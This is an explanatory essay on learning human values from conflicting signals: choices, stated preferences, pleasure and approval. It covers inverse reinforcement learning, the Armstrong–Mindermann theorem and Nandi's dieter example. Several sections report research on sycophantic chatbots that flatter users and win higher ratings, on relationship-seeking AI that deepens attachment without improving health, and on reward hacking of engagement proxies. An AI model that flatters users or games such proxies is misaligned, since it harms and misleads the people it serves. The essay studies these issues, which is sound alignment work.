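# Learning Human Values from Several Imperfect Signals

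## The signals, the hidden target and three ways to relate them

Value learning is the attempt to build AI systems that infer people's values from evidence and act on them, so that nobody has to write the goal down by hand. According to an entry on LessWrong, a forum for discussing AI alignment, the proposal originated in a 2011 paper by Daniel Dewey. Dewey wanted to give an agent a pool of possible goals instead of a single fixed one, each with a probability that depends on what the agent has observed so far. This is difficult because a machine can't observe what a person values. It can only observe signals such as what she picks, what she says, whether she smiles and how she rates things afterwards, and these often disagree.

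Suppose a woman watches short videos on her phone in bed most nights. She enjoys them, but she says she wishes she didn't watch them. *About half of Americans say they spend too much time* (Bishop, Sidoti and Anderson, 2026) reports a survey of 9,750 US adults in which 53% said they spend too much time on their smartphone. In the past year, 45% had tried to cut back, and only a quarter of those who tried said they were very or extremely successful. Most respondents (73%) said the phone helps them stay informed, while 41% said it hurts their sleep. A phone built to serve the woman has to either play the next video or stop. Her habits and enjoyment favour playing it, but her stated wish favours stopping.

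### Four signals

Researchers use "proxy" for an observable signal of this kind and "target" for what it is supposed to be evidence of, which here is a person's values. Four proxies come up repeatedly.

Choices are the easiest signal to collect, because clicks, purchases and viewing time leave records. Economists use the term "revealed preference" for what a person's choices suggest she prefers. But people sometimes make choices that are bad by their own standards. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) describes a test in which a child points at one of two trays of treats and receives the other. Three-year-olds who understand the rule still often point at the tray with five treats, and so receive the tray with two. An observer who read the pointing as a preference would conclude that these children want fewer treats.

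Adults do something similar with news. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) gave young American social media users one minute with a mock feed of eight posts and tracked what they engaged with. The researchers then showed them eight other posts of the same kinds and asked them to divide ten coins among the posts according to how much similar content they would like in an ideal feed. Participants gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources but had not engaged with them more than with low-quality ones. The final sample was only 20 people, and the researchers had kept only those who showed a gap between engagement and stated preference, so the study is better evidence of how people's choices can misrepresent their preferences than of how often this happens.

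The coins are a way of observing stated preference, what a person says she prefers. Surveys are the usual way, but people may answer them in terms they have picked up from others. Nature Asia's *Instagram users overestimate social media addiction* (2025) describes a survey of 380 US Instagram users by Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood. In it, 18% at least somewhat agreed that they were addicted to the app, while 2% showed symptoms that indicated a risk of addiction. The two researchers suspect that press coverage is a cause. They found 4,383 US news articles with the phrase "social media addiction" and 50 with "social media habit". Calling oneself addicted isn't quite the same as stating a preference, but someone who has picked up a mistaken view of her own behaviour may well misstate what she wants done about it.

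Pleasure shows in people's faces and in their answers to the question "how do you feel right now?". It depends on what a person believes, so it can mislead when those beliefs are false. Sotala draws on theories that treat an emotion as the result of an evaluation. On these theories, someone who thinks she has lost something forever feels sad, whether or not she has lost it. By the same reasoning, false good news feels as good as true good news to someone who believes it. Pleasure in a thing (liking) can also occur without the drive to get it (wanting), and vice versa. Sotala suspects that a want without any liking is closer to a compulsion than to a value.

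Approval is a person's endorsement of something on reflection, commonly collected through ratings and end-of-day reviews. Guo, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?*, had software take a screenshot of 17 people's phones every five seconds for a week, and asked them each evening which sessions they regretted. They regretted unintended use most, and within social media apps they most regretted looking at comments and at content an algorithm had recommended. An evening review gives people some distance from the moment. A rating at the end of a conversation gives them less, and flattery can raise it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their lives with an AI model that either took their side or didn't. People whose side the model took were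 about 25% more convinced that they were in the right and about 10% less willing to apologise or make repairs. They also rated the model's replies higher in quality.

### Inferring something nobody can see

A latent variable is an unobserved quantity that researchers infer from the observed variables it is assumed to influence, as a teacher infers reading ability from test answers. Treating values as a latent variable requires a few more terms, mostly from machine learning. A reward function assigns a number to each situation or response, and training pushes a system to increase that number. A crude reward function might give one point for every video watched to the end. A policy is a rule for how an agent acts in each situation, or with what probability, such as opening the app in bed on 73 nights out of 100.

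In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) distinguish two ways that inferring the reward function behind a policy can fail.

One problem is a lack of identifiability, which means that even unlimited data, together with the stated assumptions, would not single out one answer. For example, a man who always takes the stairs may want the exercise or may be afraid of lifts, and an observer can't learn which by watching him climb the same stairs again. The other problem is misspecification, a false assumption about how the target produces the signal. For example, an observer might assume that people choose what they value most when they are in fact choosing out of habit.

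The standard model of human choice in this field shows both. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, give it as

P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

where P(c) is the probability that a person makes choice c, E[U(c)] is the utility she can expect from it (how good the outcome is for her, as a number), and β measures how reliably she picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always choosing the best.

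Suppose the woman in bed picks her phone over a book on 73 nights out of 100. If β is 1, the phone must be worth about 1 unit more to her than the book, because 1/(1 + e⁻¹) is roughly 0.73. But the formula contains only the product of β and utility, so a gap of 2 units with β at one half predicts the same 73 nights. So does a gap of minus 1 with β at minus 1, which describes a person who usually picks what she values less. That last reading is absurd, but her choices alone can't rule it out, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that a built-in preference for simpler explanations doesn't either.

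The usual remedy is to assume a value for β. With β set to 1, the gap in utility is identifiable, and each further night of data makes the estimate more precise. But if she picks up the phone out of habit, the estimate converges on a number that has little to do with what she values. More data can't correct this, because the model of how she chooses is wrong.

### Three views of the target

This leaves open what the target is. Philosophers and economists have argued at length about a similar question, how people's preferences relate to their welfare, meaning what is good for them. Values cover more than welfare, since people also care about strangers, principles and the dead, but the possible answers to both questions have the same structure.

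On the identity view, the target is one of the signals. A hedonist picks pleasure, and an economist who takes revealed preference literally picks choice. When two signals conflict, the favoured one is right by definition, and the others matter only as far as they help predict it. If value is choice, the woman in bed values her videos, and her complaint about them doesn't count against that.

Hardly anyone defends the view in this simple form, because people choose things under false beliefs about what they are getting. *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (Fumagalli, 2025) argues for a more careful version, in which welfare consists in the satisfaction of informed preferences, the ones a person is able to form from accurate information and considered judgement. These differ from actual preferences, which may rest on mistakes, and from the ideal preferences a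 person would have with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities, a standard Fumagalli considers untenable. The revision is reasonable, but nobody has a record of the woman's informed preferences. A system would have to infer them from what she does and says, so even under this theory there is a hidden quantity to estimate.

The construction view makes the target a function of several signals, much as a cost-of-living index is a function of prices. Statisticians choose the basket of goods, and the index they compute is not an estimate of some truer index. If the videos score +8 for pleasure and −6 for stated preference, equal weights give a total of +1 and the phone plays the next one. Weights of 0.4 and 0.6 give −0.4, and the phone stops. On this view, the formula determines the answer whenever the signals conflict, and no further fact could make that answer right or wrong.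 A critic can still call the weights unfair or unhelpful, but one who says that they miss what the woman really wants has left the construction view, since "really" refers to something other than the formula.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences out of reasons and values, often while making a decision. Since values are inputs to that process, the argument doesn't support defining them as a formula over ratings and clicks.

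On the evidence view, the target is separate from the signals, which are evidence about it in the way thermometer readings are evidence about temperature. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, take this position about welfare. They deny that welfare is the satisfaction of preferences, since people may prefer what is worse for them out of false belief and don't always have their own interests in mind. They still consider preferences reliable indicators of what is good for people when those people are concerned with their own interests and are reasonably good judges of what will serve them. On this view, a conflict between signals means that at least one of them is misleading on this occasion. Which one is a question of fact, and answering it requires an account of when each signal goes wrong. Agreement between signals is weaker evidence than it might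 seem, because an advertisement can move what a person buys and what she says she wants in the same direction.

An obvious worry about the evidence view is how anyone could check it. *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (2015) raises a version of this worry, arguing that even if preferences are only evidence, someone still has to show that they are sufficiently reliable evidence, or the best there is. This is harder because Hausman and McPherson want their position to be independent of any philosophical theory of well-being, and it is difficult to test an instrument without some idea of what it measures. The evidence view also assumes that the hidden target exists. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, argue that latent-variable models of the sort psychologists use for test scores have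 a consistent interpretation only if the latent variable is real. An engineer who fits such a model to clicks and ratings, then describes the result as just a handy summary of them, is defending the construction view with a model that assumes the evidence view.

### Identification, wrong assumptions and optimisation

Whichever view is correct, a method for learning values can fail in three ways, and avoiding one is little evidence that it will avoid the others. The data may not identify the target, or the assumptions may be false. Even if the data identify the target and the assumptions hold, the method may still fail once a system starts to optimise what it has learned.

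When the data don't identify the target, a set of reward functions fits them equally well. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call this the feasible set and propose acting to do as well as possible under the worst reward function in it. This caution is sensible provided the true reward function is in the set, but a false assumption about how people choose can exclude it. Skalse and Abate think it important to know how much damage such an assumption does, because no realistic model of human behaviour will ever be completely free of error. The problem is manageable if a slightly wrong model gives a slightly wrong reward function, but may be insurmountable in practice if such a model can give a badly wrong one. They cite experiments in which misspecified models led to large errors, though the errors shrank as the models improved.

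Optimisation is different because it changes the world that the signals come from. Kim and colleagues point out that feed algorithms treat engagement as endorsement and then amplify similar content. One of their participants had once liked a post about a conspiracy theory and was then shown many more, which they didn't want. Cheng and colleagues describe a similar loop in chatbots. Users prefer the model that flatters them, so developers have little reason to train the flattery out, and training on users' preferences may add to it. The result is reward hacking, in which a system scores higher on the proxy while doing worse on the target. Dewey made a similar argument against plain reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to collect as much reward as it can. He argued that an agent that maximises a specific reward may end up far from what the reward was supposed to represent.

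### What alignment papers mean by "values"

Most researchers who work on value alignment don't say which view of the target they hold. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on the subject and found that 79% neither define nor describe values. Preferences stand in for values in 82% of the papers, 90% treat values as measurable, and 87% use some form of utility maximisation. Only 9% base values on principles instead.

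These figures come from a sample that leans towards preferences. It consists of papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite at least one of four well-known works, most of which are about training AI systems on human preferences. Pairs of annotators agreed only about 75% of the time on whether a paper defines value, which is low for a question with so few possible answers, and about 86% of the time on whether a paper treats values as preferences or as principles. These limitations can't easily explain the pattern, which fits what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues had already described as the field's "preferentist" approach.

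The 82% figure can't show why researchers use preferences. A researcher might train a system on preference data because they think values just are preferences, or because they think preferences are fallible evidence of something else and have nothing better to use. Smart and colleagues asked whether each paper treats values as revealed preferences or as prescribed principles, so their classification doesn't distinguish between these two reasons.

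## A trial in which pleasure, attachment and well-being came apart

Preferences indicate values most reliably when people enjoy what they want, as they usually do. In the 1980s, most neuroscientists attributed this to dopamine, a brain chemical they thought produced the pleasure that makes rewards worth pursuing. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, Berridge (2018) recalls sharing this view until experiments on rats contradicted it.

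### Liking and wanting

Rats, like human babies, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, which gives researchers a sign of pleasure that doesn't depend on whether the animal seeks food. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) reports that rats with 98–99% of the dopamine gone from the relevant brain areas never ate or drank of their own accord, but still licked their lips normally when experimenters put a sweet solution in their mouths. Berridge had expected them to stop enjoying sugar. His group also used electrodes to promote dopamine release in other rats, which made them intensely eager to eat but didn't make them like the food more.

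Berridge puts "wanting" in quotation marks to distinguish this drive, which the sight or smell of a reward can set off, from a considered desire. A smoker who sincerely wants to quit may still feel a pull at the sight of a lighter. The pull can even go unnoticed. In one experiment that Robinson and Berridge describe, cocaine users could press one button for a salt solution or another for a dose of cocaine too small to feel. They said both buttons were worthless, but they pressed the cocaine button more often.

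Some of the best human evidence that wanting and liking can separate comes from medicine. Certain drugs for Parkinson's disease stimulate dopamine receptors directly, and up to 45% of patients who take them may develop strong new urges, for example to gamble or shop. Some patients also crave far more of their medication than doctors prescribed, though they don't necessarily like it more than other patients do. In a ten-year study of drinkers, those who developed alcohol use disorder wanted alcohol more over time, while their liking for it stayed high and stable.

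The chemistry is less clear-cut in healthy people. Korb, Götzendorfer and colleagues (2020), in *Dopaminergic and opioidergic regulation during anticipation and consumption*, gave 131 volunteers a dopamine blocker, an opioid blocker or a placebo, then had them squeeze a handle to earn chocolate milk or a gentle caress. Both drugs reduced how hard people squeezed for the milk, but neither changed how much they said they wanted or liked it. *Opioid antagonism modulates wanting-related frontostriatal connectivity* reports a trial in which the opioid blocker reduced wanting and the dopamine blocker had no robust effect, contrary to what the rat experiments would suggest. Rolls's theory of motivation also gives a reason to expect liking and wanting to go together most of the time. As *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* presents the theory, the same genes or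 the same learning specify both what an animal works for and what it enjoys getting.

So liking and wanting can diverge, at least in addiction and when researchers or doctors interfere with the brain. It is less clear how often they diverge in ordinary life.

### A month with five versions of a chatbot

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, looked for a separation of this kind in people who talk to AI. They ran two randomised trials with 3,534 UK adults in total. Everyone talked to the same language model, Llama-3.1-70B, in one of five versions that differed in how warm and personal the replies were. The researchers made the versions with a steering vector, which changes a model's internal activity directly:

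h′ = h + λv

where h is the model's activity as it produces a reply, v is a pattern of activity associated with relationship-seeking replies, and λ is the dose. At λ = 0 the model is unchanged. At λ = 1 the replies are warm and humorous, with simulated emotion and claims of lived experience, and at λ = −1 they are cold and formal. The remaining versions used 0.5 and −0.5. A written instruction could also make a model warmer, but users can talk a model out of its instructions, and the dose would be harder to control. In a separate test with 297 people, the model seemed steadily more relationship-seeking as λ rose, and its replies stayed about as coherent.

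In the larger trial, 2,028 people talked to the AI for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the smaller one, 1,506 people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later. Random assignment determined which version of the AI each person got, whether they discussed emotional and personal matters or UK policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. Memory had little effect on most outcomes. People in the four-week trial rated the AI after every conversation and their attachment to it once a week. Before and after the month, they filled in standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social ties and general well-being.

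The table compares the two relationship-seeking versions with the two relationship-avoiding ones over the four weeks. Most ratings ran from 0 to 100.

| Signal | When people gave it | Difference for relationship-seeking AI |
|---|---|---|
| Engagingness | After each conversation | +7.40 points |
| Likeability | After each conversation | +5.44 points |
| Helpfulness | After each conversation | +0.22 points (not significant) |
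| Momentary mood | Before and after conversations | +2.53 points |
| Separation distress | Weekly | +6.04 points |
| Feeling understood by the AI | Weekly | +10.34 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | Start and end of the month | +5.83 points |
| Emotional health | Start and end of the month | −0.02 standard deviations (not significant) |
| Social health | Start and end of the month | +0.05 standard deviations (not significant) |

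People enjoyed relationship-seeking AI more and became more attached to it, but they didn't find it more useful and their health didn't measurably improve. The effects on pleasure were modest, at 5 to 7 points out of 100. The evidence against a large average health benefit from a month of use is fairly strong, because the 95% confidence interval for the effect on emotional health runs only from −0.10 to +0.06 standard deviations. Some individuals may still have benefited.

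Engagingness and attachment peaked at a λ of about 0.5, and people liked the warmest version less. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. The median 2025 model behaved like their own model at a λ of about 0.28, so commercial models were already fairly close to the most appealing level of warmth.

### How the ratings changed

In the first session, relationship-seeking AI had an 11-point lead in engagingness. By the twentieth, the lead had shrunk by 62%, to 4 points. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19. If both trends had continued at the same rate, the lead would have disappeared after about 11 more sessions, but the trial ended too early to test this.

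The order did reverse for conversation topics. People who discussed emotional matters initially rated the AI 2.6 points more engaging than people who discussed policy did. This gap shrank by 0.22 points per session, so on the fitted trend it closed by about the thirteenth session, and policy conversations were rated slightly more engaging by the end of the month. Measuring only first conversations would therefore have favored emotional topics.

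Attachment grew over the month. Separation distress rose by 1.92 points a week across all versions, and faster for the warmer ones, though most of the increase came in the final week, when people were about to lose access to the AI. Growing attachment and falling pleasure aren't necessarily a bad combination. As Kirk and colleagues point out, excitement also fades in long human relationships while healthy attachment deepens. They consider the pattern worrying here because people felt less understood by the AI over time and the month brought no benefit to health. If they are right, stronger attachment can be a good or bad sign depending on what else is happening, and a formula that gave it a fixed weight would get one of the two cases wrong.

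Kirk and colleagues also fitted separate trends in liking and separation distress for each person. About 23% of people liked the AI less over time while feeling sadder about stopping, with any downward slope counted as a decline, however slight. That is fewer than the roughly 29% expected if the two trends were unrelated, given that about 68% of people became sadder about stopping and about 43% liked the AI less. Within individuals, pleasure and attachment therefore tended to move together. The comparison between versions is more informative, because people were randomly assigned to them. For roughly every 20 people who got a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more person showed both less liking and more distress.

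### Is this attachment "wanting"?

Kirk and colleagues measure wanting as separation distress, using a single item that asked people how much they agreed that they felt sad that the week's conversations were over. Wanting in Berridge's sense doesn't require sadness, and people can be unaware of it. The item is closer to a measure of withdrawal distress. Robinson and Berridge reject rival theories in which withdrawal is the main cause of addiction, partly because people often relapse long after withdrawal has passed. The trial is good evidence that average pleasure and average attachment can move in opposite directions, but weaker evidence that relationship-seeking AI produces cravings.

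Behaviour would be better evidence than self-reports, but the researchers paid participants to talk to the AI on a schedule, so the number of conversations shows little about how much anyone wanted them. The most useful behavioural test came at the end, when participants learned that the servers were about to shut down and could either say goodbye to their AI or leave at once. Their pay was fixed, so they earned nothing extra for staying to say goodbye. After a month of conversations 44% said goodbye, compared with 28% after a single session. That so many did so after one session suggests that a good deal of the behaviour is politeness. The rest may be attachment, although participants weren't randomly assigned to the two trials, so other differences between the groups could contribute.

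In the four-week trial, goodbyes were most common with moderately warm AI, but they were also common with the coldest version. Goodbye rates didn't differ significantly overall between the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions. Kirk and colleagues suspect that people were curious how such a cold AI would respond. About 16% of those who said goodbye to the coldest version felt worse about it afterwards, compared with 2–3.5% for the other versions.

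The rise in people's intention to seek AI companionship poses a different problem for value learning, because using the AI changed this stated preference. A single session had no such effect a month later. A company that trained its next model on what these people said they wanted would partly be responding to demand that its previous model had created.

### Which version is best?

Suppose a developer must choose between a moderately warm and a moderately cold version of a model. Ratings clearly favour the warm version in the first conversation, but by much less in the twentieth. Helpfulness and health give little reason to prefer either. If the developer counts separation distress as a harm, the case for the cold version strengthens over the month, because the warm version's lead in pleasure shrinks while the distress grows. Kirk and colleagues note that companies usually train models on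 preferences from single interactions, when relationship-seeking AI is most appealing. OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update of 2025, covered in a later section, was a related failure.

The health questionnaires are another proxy for well-being, so their results aren't decisive. The answers are self-reports, and Berridge argues that people sometimes construct such reports as explanations instead of reading their emotions accurately. The scores also depend on how researchers combine the answers. Kirk and colleagues reduced 23 questions to two scores, one for emotional and one for social health, which together captured 55.5% of the variation in the answers. People also value things that might never affect such a score, such as not being deceived about who cares for them. The health results are therefore evidence against one kind of benefit, but they can't show whether the conversations were worth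 having for some other reason.

A month may also be too short for effects on health to appear. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform where people talk to chatbot characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who kept using the chatbots heavily for social purposes reported lower well-being, and less time with other people in person mainly explained the link. This fits the idea that chatbots displace human company, but the study didn't assign people to use chatbots, and more than 60% of the original group didn't complete the second survey. The researchers also measured current chatbot use, time with others and well-being in the same follow-up survey, so unhappy or isolated people may have turned to chatbots more.

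Some studies have found benefits. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, cites a six-week study in which a wellness-oriented AI companion improved college students' emotional and general well-being, relative to students who didn't get the app. It also cites a study in which daily texting with a randomly assigned human peer reduced loneliness more than daily texting with a chatbot. A companion designed for wellness is a different product from a general-purpose model with a warmer manner, so it could improve well-being even if the general-purpose model doesn't.

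### When people choose for themselves

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) asked 500 US adults to choose between versions of a model, which participants in the trials by Kirk and colleagues did not do. Each person described a personal situation and discussed it with three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o: a sycophantic one that affirmed their views, a neutral one and one that challenged them. They had three turns of conversation with each version, in random order and without descriptive labels. When asked which version they would most want to continue talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected from random choice. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than other participants to say that their choice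 gave the most useful advice.

In a separate study, the same researchers randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to one of the three versions or to no AI at all. Those with an AI had 12 conversations about personal problems over three weeks. People with the sycophantic version felt better after their conversations and found them more helpful than people with the neutral version did, but they were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 versus 5.70 on a 7-point scale). They didn't spend less time with others, and the researchers found no difference in emotional well-being between the AI versions. Whether the sycophantic version looks better than the neutral one, worse or no different therefore depends on which of these outcomes is measured.

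The drop in social satisfaction is small, and the researchers preregistered the measure as exploratory, so it needs replication. They also chose discussion topics about actions of questionable wisdom, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where uncritical support is most likely to do harm. They attribute the drop to the sycophantic AI raising people's standards. People in the neutral group felt more understood by other humans than by the AI, by 0.56 points, but in the sycophantic group this gap was only 0.13. The smaller gap statistically accounted for 41% of the drop in satisfaction. This is suggestive, but the researchers randomly assigned the AI, not the gap, so something else may have changed both the gap and satisfaction.

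People in the sycophantic and neutral groups felt more understood by the AI over three weeks, whereas participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues felt less understood over four. The studies differ in several ways that might explain this conflict. Half of Kirk's participants discussed policy with an AI that argued for one side, and a warm AI doesn't necessarily agree with its user. Until someone resolves the conflict, the decline in Kirk's trial is a weak reason for treating attachment to AI as unhealthy in general.

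We also don't know whether people would keep choosing sycophantic AI after using it for longer. The 500 people who were given a choice made it after a few minutes, and the people who used sycophantic AI for three weeks had been assigned to it. A study could test this by offering people the choice again after three weeks of use.

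## A dieter's conflict and the construction of one utility function

A system that measures pleasure, wanting and approval separately still has to decide what to do when they conflict. One option is to turn each signal into a reward function and combine these into a single function for the system to maximise. *Acknowledging Human Preference Types to Support Value Learning* (Nandi, 2018) proposes such a scheme. It starts from evidence that people can want something without liking it, or like it without wanting it, and adds approving as a third type of preference.

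### Three reward functions for Bob

All three types are mostly hidden, so Nandi pairs each with something observable. People act in an environment with a fixed list of states, such as the possible states of a living room. Software creates a liking function by classifying their facial expressions in each state and converting them into numbers. Body language and questionnaires could serve the same purpose. The wanting function comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from what people do. The approving function comes from asking people to assign a number to each state.

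Nandi considers the types independent because there is an example of every combination of positive and negative. People like and want chocolate without approving of it, and they like and approve of hobbies they never get round to. But the measurements may still not be independent. A dieter who turns down cake may want it badly but refuse because they disapprove of eating it. A wanting function inferred from that choice already includes some approval, so adding the approving function counts that approval twice.

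Nandi's main example is Bob, who is on a diet but has a sweet tooth. He can see sugar and eat it, see it and resist, or never see it.

| | Ate sugar | Resisted it | Never saw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liking | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Wanting | 20 | −20 | 0 |
| Approving | −10 | 5 | 5 |
| Sum | 15 | −15 | 5 |

An unweighted sum of the three scores favours eating the sugar. If approving counts double, eating it scores 5 and never seeing it scores 10, so a household robot would hide the biscuits. Never seeing the sugar scores highest once approving has more than about 1.67 times the weight of each of the other two. A rule that picks the option with the best worst score also favours never seeing it, because its lowest score is 0, compared with −10 for eating it and −20 for resisting.

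Nandi tries three other rules. The first follows wanting alone, and the second penalises the squared distance of each score from 100. Both favour eating the sugar. The third sets an option's value to its worst score if that is below −5. Otherwise, the value is the option's approving score if that is below 0, and the average of all three scores if it isn't. This rule favours never seeing the sugar.

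The third rule doesn't always rank an option higher when it is better on all three scores, although Nandi lists this among three requirements the rule satisfies. The other two are that approval can sometimes veto an option and that the rule discourages large gaps between the scores. An option that scores −4 for liking, −4 for wanting and −1 for approving has a value of −1. One that scores −3, −3 and 1 is better on all three, but its value is the average, about −1.67. Changing the thresholds doesn't help as long as the second is higher than the first, because the rule averages the low liking and wanting scores back in once an option crosses the second threshold.

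### Why the scale is a value judgement

A better formula could fix that problem, but any formula still needs a scale for each signal. If Bob rates his approval from −20 to 20 instead of −10 to 10, all his approval scores may double while his opinions stay the same. This is harmless if a system uses approval alone, since multiplying a reward function by a positive number doesn't change which option is best. But when the system adds approval to another signal, the range of the rating scale can determine whether Bob eats the sugar.

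The worst-score rule also depends on where zero lies. If Bob's approval scores are all 15 points higher, at 5, 20 and 20, the worst score for eating sugar is 5 and the worst for never seeing it is still 0, so the rule now favours eating it.

Nandi proposes normalising the functions to make them comparable. An obvious method is to rescale each one to run from 0 to 1. Eating the sugar then scores 2, never seeing it 1.5 and resisting it 1. This method assumes that the largest difference in Bob's pleasure matters exactly as much as the largest difference in his approval, which is a substantive claim about what is good for Bob.

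The result also depends on which states are listed. Suppose the researchers add a holiday that Bob gives a liking score of 50, with wanting and approval scores within the existing ranges. On the new scale, his liking for sugar shrinks from 1 to 0.1, and the total for eating it falls to 1.1. Never seeing sugar now ranks above eating it, even though Bob can't go on the holiday tonight and feels the same about sugar as before. This reversal violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, one of the criteria that Nandi borrows from voting theory.

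More accurate measurements of pleasure and approval wouldn't settle how much approval a given amount of pleasure is worth. Whoever sets that exchange rate decides how far Bob's enjoyment should count against his considered judgement. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise the deeper difficulty that some values may be incommensurable. If so, there may be no correct exchange rate, even though Bob can choose between dessert and his diet.

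Nandi suggests several ways to choose a formula, and they imply different views of the target. One is to give more weight to the signals that researchers measure more accurately. This makes sense if all three signals are evidence of the same thing, as thermometer readings are, but if they measure different things, accuracy is no reason to give a craving more weight. Another is to fit the formula to how satisfied people are in hindsight. Hindsight would then be an anchor, a signal whose relation to the target the designer assumes, and the weights could be right or wrong relative to it. A third is to ask people how they want their own preferences combined. Nandi also suggests that a system could treat conflict between the signals as a warning that one of its measurements is wrong, and ask Bob for confirmation. This is sensible on any view of the target, though it lets his answer override the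 other signals.

### How opposite goals can explain the same behaviour

The scheme also assumes that a system can get a wanting function from Bob's behaviour in the first place. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how much this requires. They describe a person's policy π as the output of a planner p applied to a reward function R:

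π = p(R)

The planner includes all of the person's rationality, biases and bad habits. An observer who knows the policy has to work out both p and R. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, to keep the problem separate from any shortage of data.

Even then, any reward function fits if nothing constrains the planner, because one possible planner ignores the reward and outputs π. Researchers usually deal with such problems by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and find that some absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be.

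| Explanation of Bob | Reward function | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 for everything | Ignores the reward and does what Bob does |
| Fully rational | 1 for whatever Bob does in each situation, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the highest reward |
| Fully anti-rational | −1 for whatever Bob does in each situation, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the lowest reward |

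For any planner and reward function that fit Bob, one short instruction that applies the planner to the reward produces his policy. So even the simplest pair can't be much shorter than the policy. Each pair in the table is the policy plus a few lines of code, so all three are close to the minimum length.

Their other result concerns the explanation that a sensible observer would give. Suppose Bob really does want to be slim and has a weakness for sugar, which gives some pair (p, R). Define −p as the planner that treats any reward function the way p treats its negative. Then

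−p(−R) = p(R) = π

so the negated pair fits equally well. It describes a man who wants the opposite of everything Bob wants and is bad at getting it in exactly the mirrored way. The two explanations agree about what Bob will do at every party for the rest of his life, and they differ in length by little more than two minus signs. But an AI that acted on −R would work against Bob on every point.

This is a problem for methods that combine several signals, because smiling and answering questionnaires are behaviour too. Adding them to the record makes Bob's policy longer but rules out none of these explanations. Nandi's scheme rules them out by assuming that people smile at what they like, seek what they want and truthfully say what they approve of. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions like these normative. They concern which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational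 behaviour, and observation alone can't supply them. More signals therefore help only if the designer has a good assumption about what each one means.

### What the theorem leaves open

The result doesn't make value learning impossible. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few normative assumptions, together with enough data, would determine the rest. They point out that people constantly judge each other's preferences and irrationality, and often agree. People must therefore share assumptions that they didn't learn from observing behaviour.

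It also does not prove that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, which Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture from informal arguments. A full account of someone's biases would need a lot of detail, such as why seeing an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for chocolate more than it changes what they will pay for wine. Judgements of rationality also differ between cultures, and even within one person at different times. These are good reasons to think any sensible account of Bob is complex. But Bob's behaviour is complex too, and the shortest program that produces it might work by representing his actual goals and biases. The absurd explanations, which have to include the policy, would then be slightly longer than the sensible one.

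Even so, simplicity would offer little protection against the negated pair. It is at most a few symbols longer than the sensible explanation, and which of the two is shorter may depend on the programming language. The choice of language matters for the whole theorem, since someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such cases by requiring a "reasonable" language, a term nobody has defined satisfactorily.

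The theorem also covers only what people do, not how they decide to do it. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a poker player with a strong hand that only one unlikely holding could beat. Her opponent is betting confidently, and she calls. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing and be inferring from his confidence that he holds the winning cards. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this situation, but her decision procedure would distinguish them, because she would estimate her chances from the cards in the first case and from her opponent's manner in the second. This works only if an observer knows what the parts of the procedure represent, which is hard to establish for a computer program and harder for a brain, because neurons have no labelled variables.

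### Building a utility function from partial preferences

Armstrong based his later research agenda on this exception. He describes the agenda in the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019). He proposes to find the pieces of a person's preferences in her mental models and combine them into one utility function that covers every possible outcome.

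The utility function is built from "partial preferences". For example, someone going to a film may prefer to take a friend, and her mental model of the evening contains little besides the film, herself and the friend. Bob's partial preferences might include "that cake would be nice" and "I'd rather be slimmer". Each has a weight that reflects how strongly he holds it.

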